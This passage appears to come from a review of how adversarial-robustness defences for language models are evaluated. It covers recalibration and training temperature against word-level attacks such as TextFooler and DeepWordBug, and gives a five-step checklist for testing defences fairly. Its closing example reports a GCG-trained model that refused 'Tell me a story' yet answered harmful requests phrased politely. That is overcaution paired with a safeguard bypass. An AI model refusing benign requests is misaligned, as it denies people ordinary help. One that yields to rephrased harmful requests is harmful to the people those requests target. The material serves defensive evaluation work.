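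Standard recalibration doesn't always restore an attack's effectiveness. When Raina and colleagues made the model underconfident instead, its accuracy under DeepWordBug was 32.2%, and recalibration lowered it only to 31.5%. Searching directly for the temperature that made the attack most effective lowered it to 22.0%.

Such overconfidence would probably have blocked TextFooler and PWWS as well as Yoo and Qi's own attack. TextFooler and PWWS still defeated Yoo and Qi's retrained BERT on SNLI, so its gain is more likely real but narrow. The noise that Yang and colleagues added when training their dialogue model is more of a concern, because the model can reduce its loss by moving the two scores further apart. Anyone who runs a proper search against that model should recalibrate it first. The same applies to the large gains from PGD and FreeLB on news topics, which were measured under attacks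 without recalibration.

Raina and colleagues also found that training with a high temperature produces robustness gains that remain after recalibration. The high temperature forces the model to separate its scores more widely, and recalibration does not remove that separation. On film reviews, a training temperature of 200 raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 18.8% to 26.8%.

Other datasets didn't show the same benefit. On QNLI, the task closest to entailment, the best average was 23.5%, up from 20.7%, and this 2.8-point gain is smaller than the variation between training runs. On news topics, a temperature of 20 lowered accuracy from 29.5% to 23.5%, although it helped when the model trained on only a tenth of the news data.

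### A fair test for a defence

A convincing test of a defended entailment model would run the same steps on an undefended copy and include at least the following:

1. Use attacks that played no part in the training, and make at least one of them a different kind. A model that trained on synonym swaps should also face typos and added phrases such as "and true is true". People should check that the edits preserve the correct label.
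2. Run a new search against the complete defended system, including any detector or rewriter, and let the attacker know how the defence works. Repeat the search at several temperatures.
3. Repeat the test on a dataset that the developers didn't use for training or for choosing settings, with premises the model has never seen. Test again after any further fine-tuning.
4. Report clean accuracy beside accuracy under attack. In the conversation entailment experiment, the model that gained most on edited hypotheses also got fewer of the original ones right.
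5. Give correct answers, wrong answers and refusals as shares of all inputs, for ordinary inputs as well as attacked ones.

A test can miss unnecessary refusals if its ordinary inputs don't resemble the attacked ones. Xhonneux and colleagues examined an earlier model trained against GCG. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", apparently because the harmful requests in its training data were also phrased as commands. It also answered harmful requests if the user asked politely. Standard knowledge tests had missed the unnecessary refusals because they don't use the chat format that triggered them.
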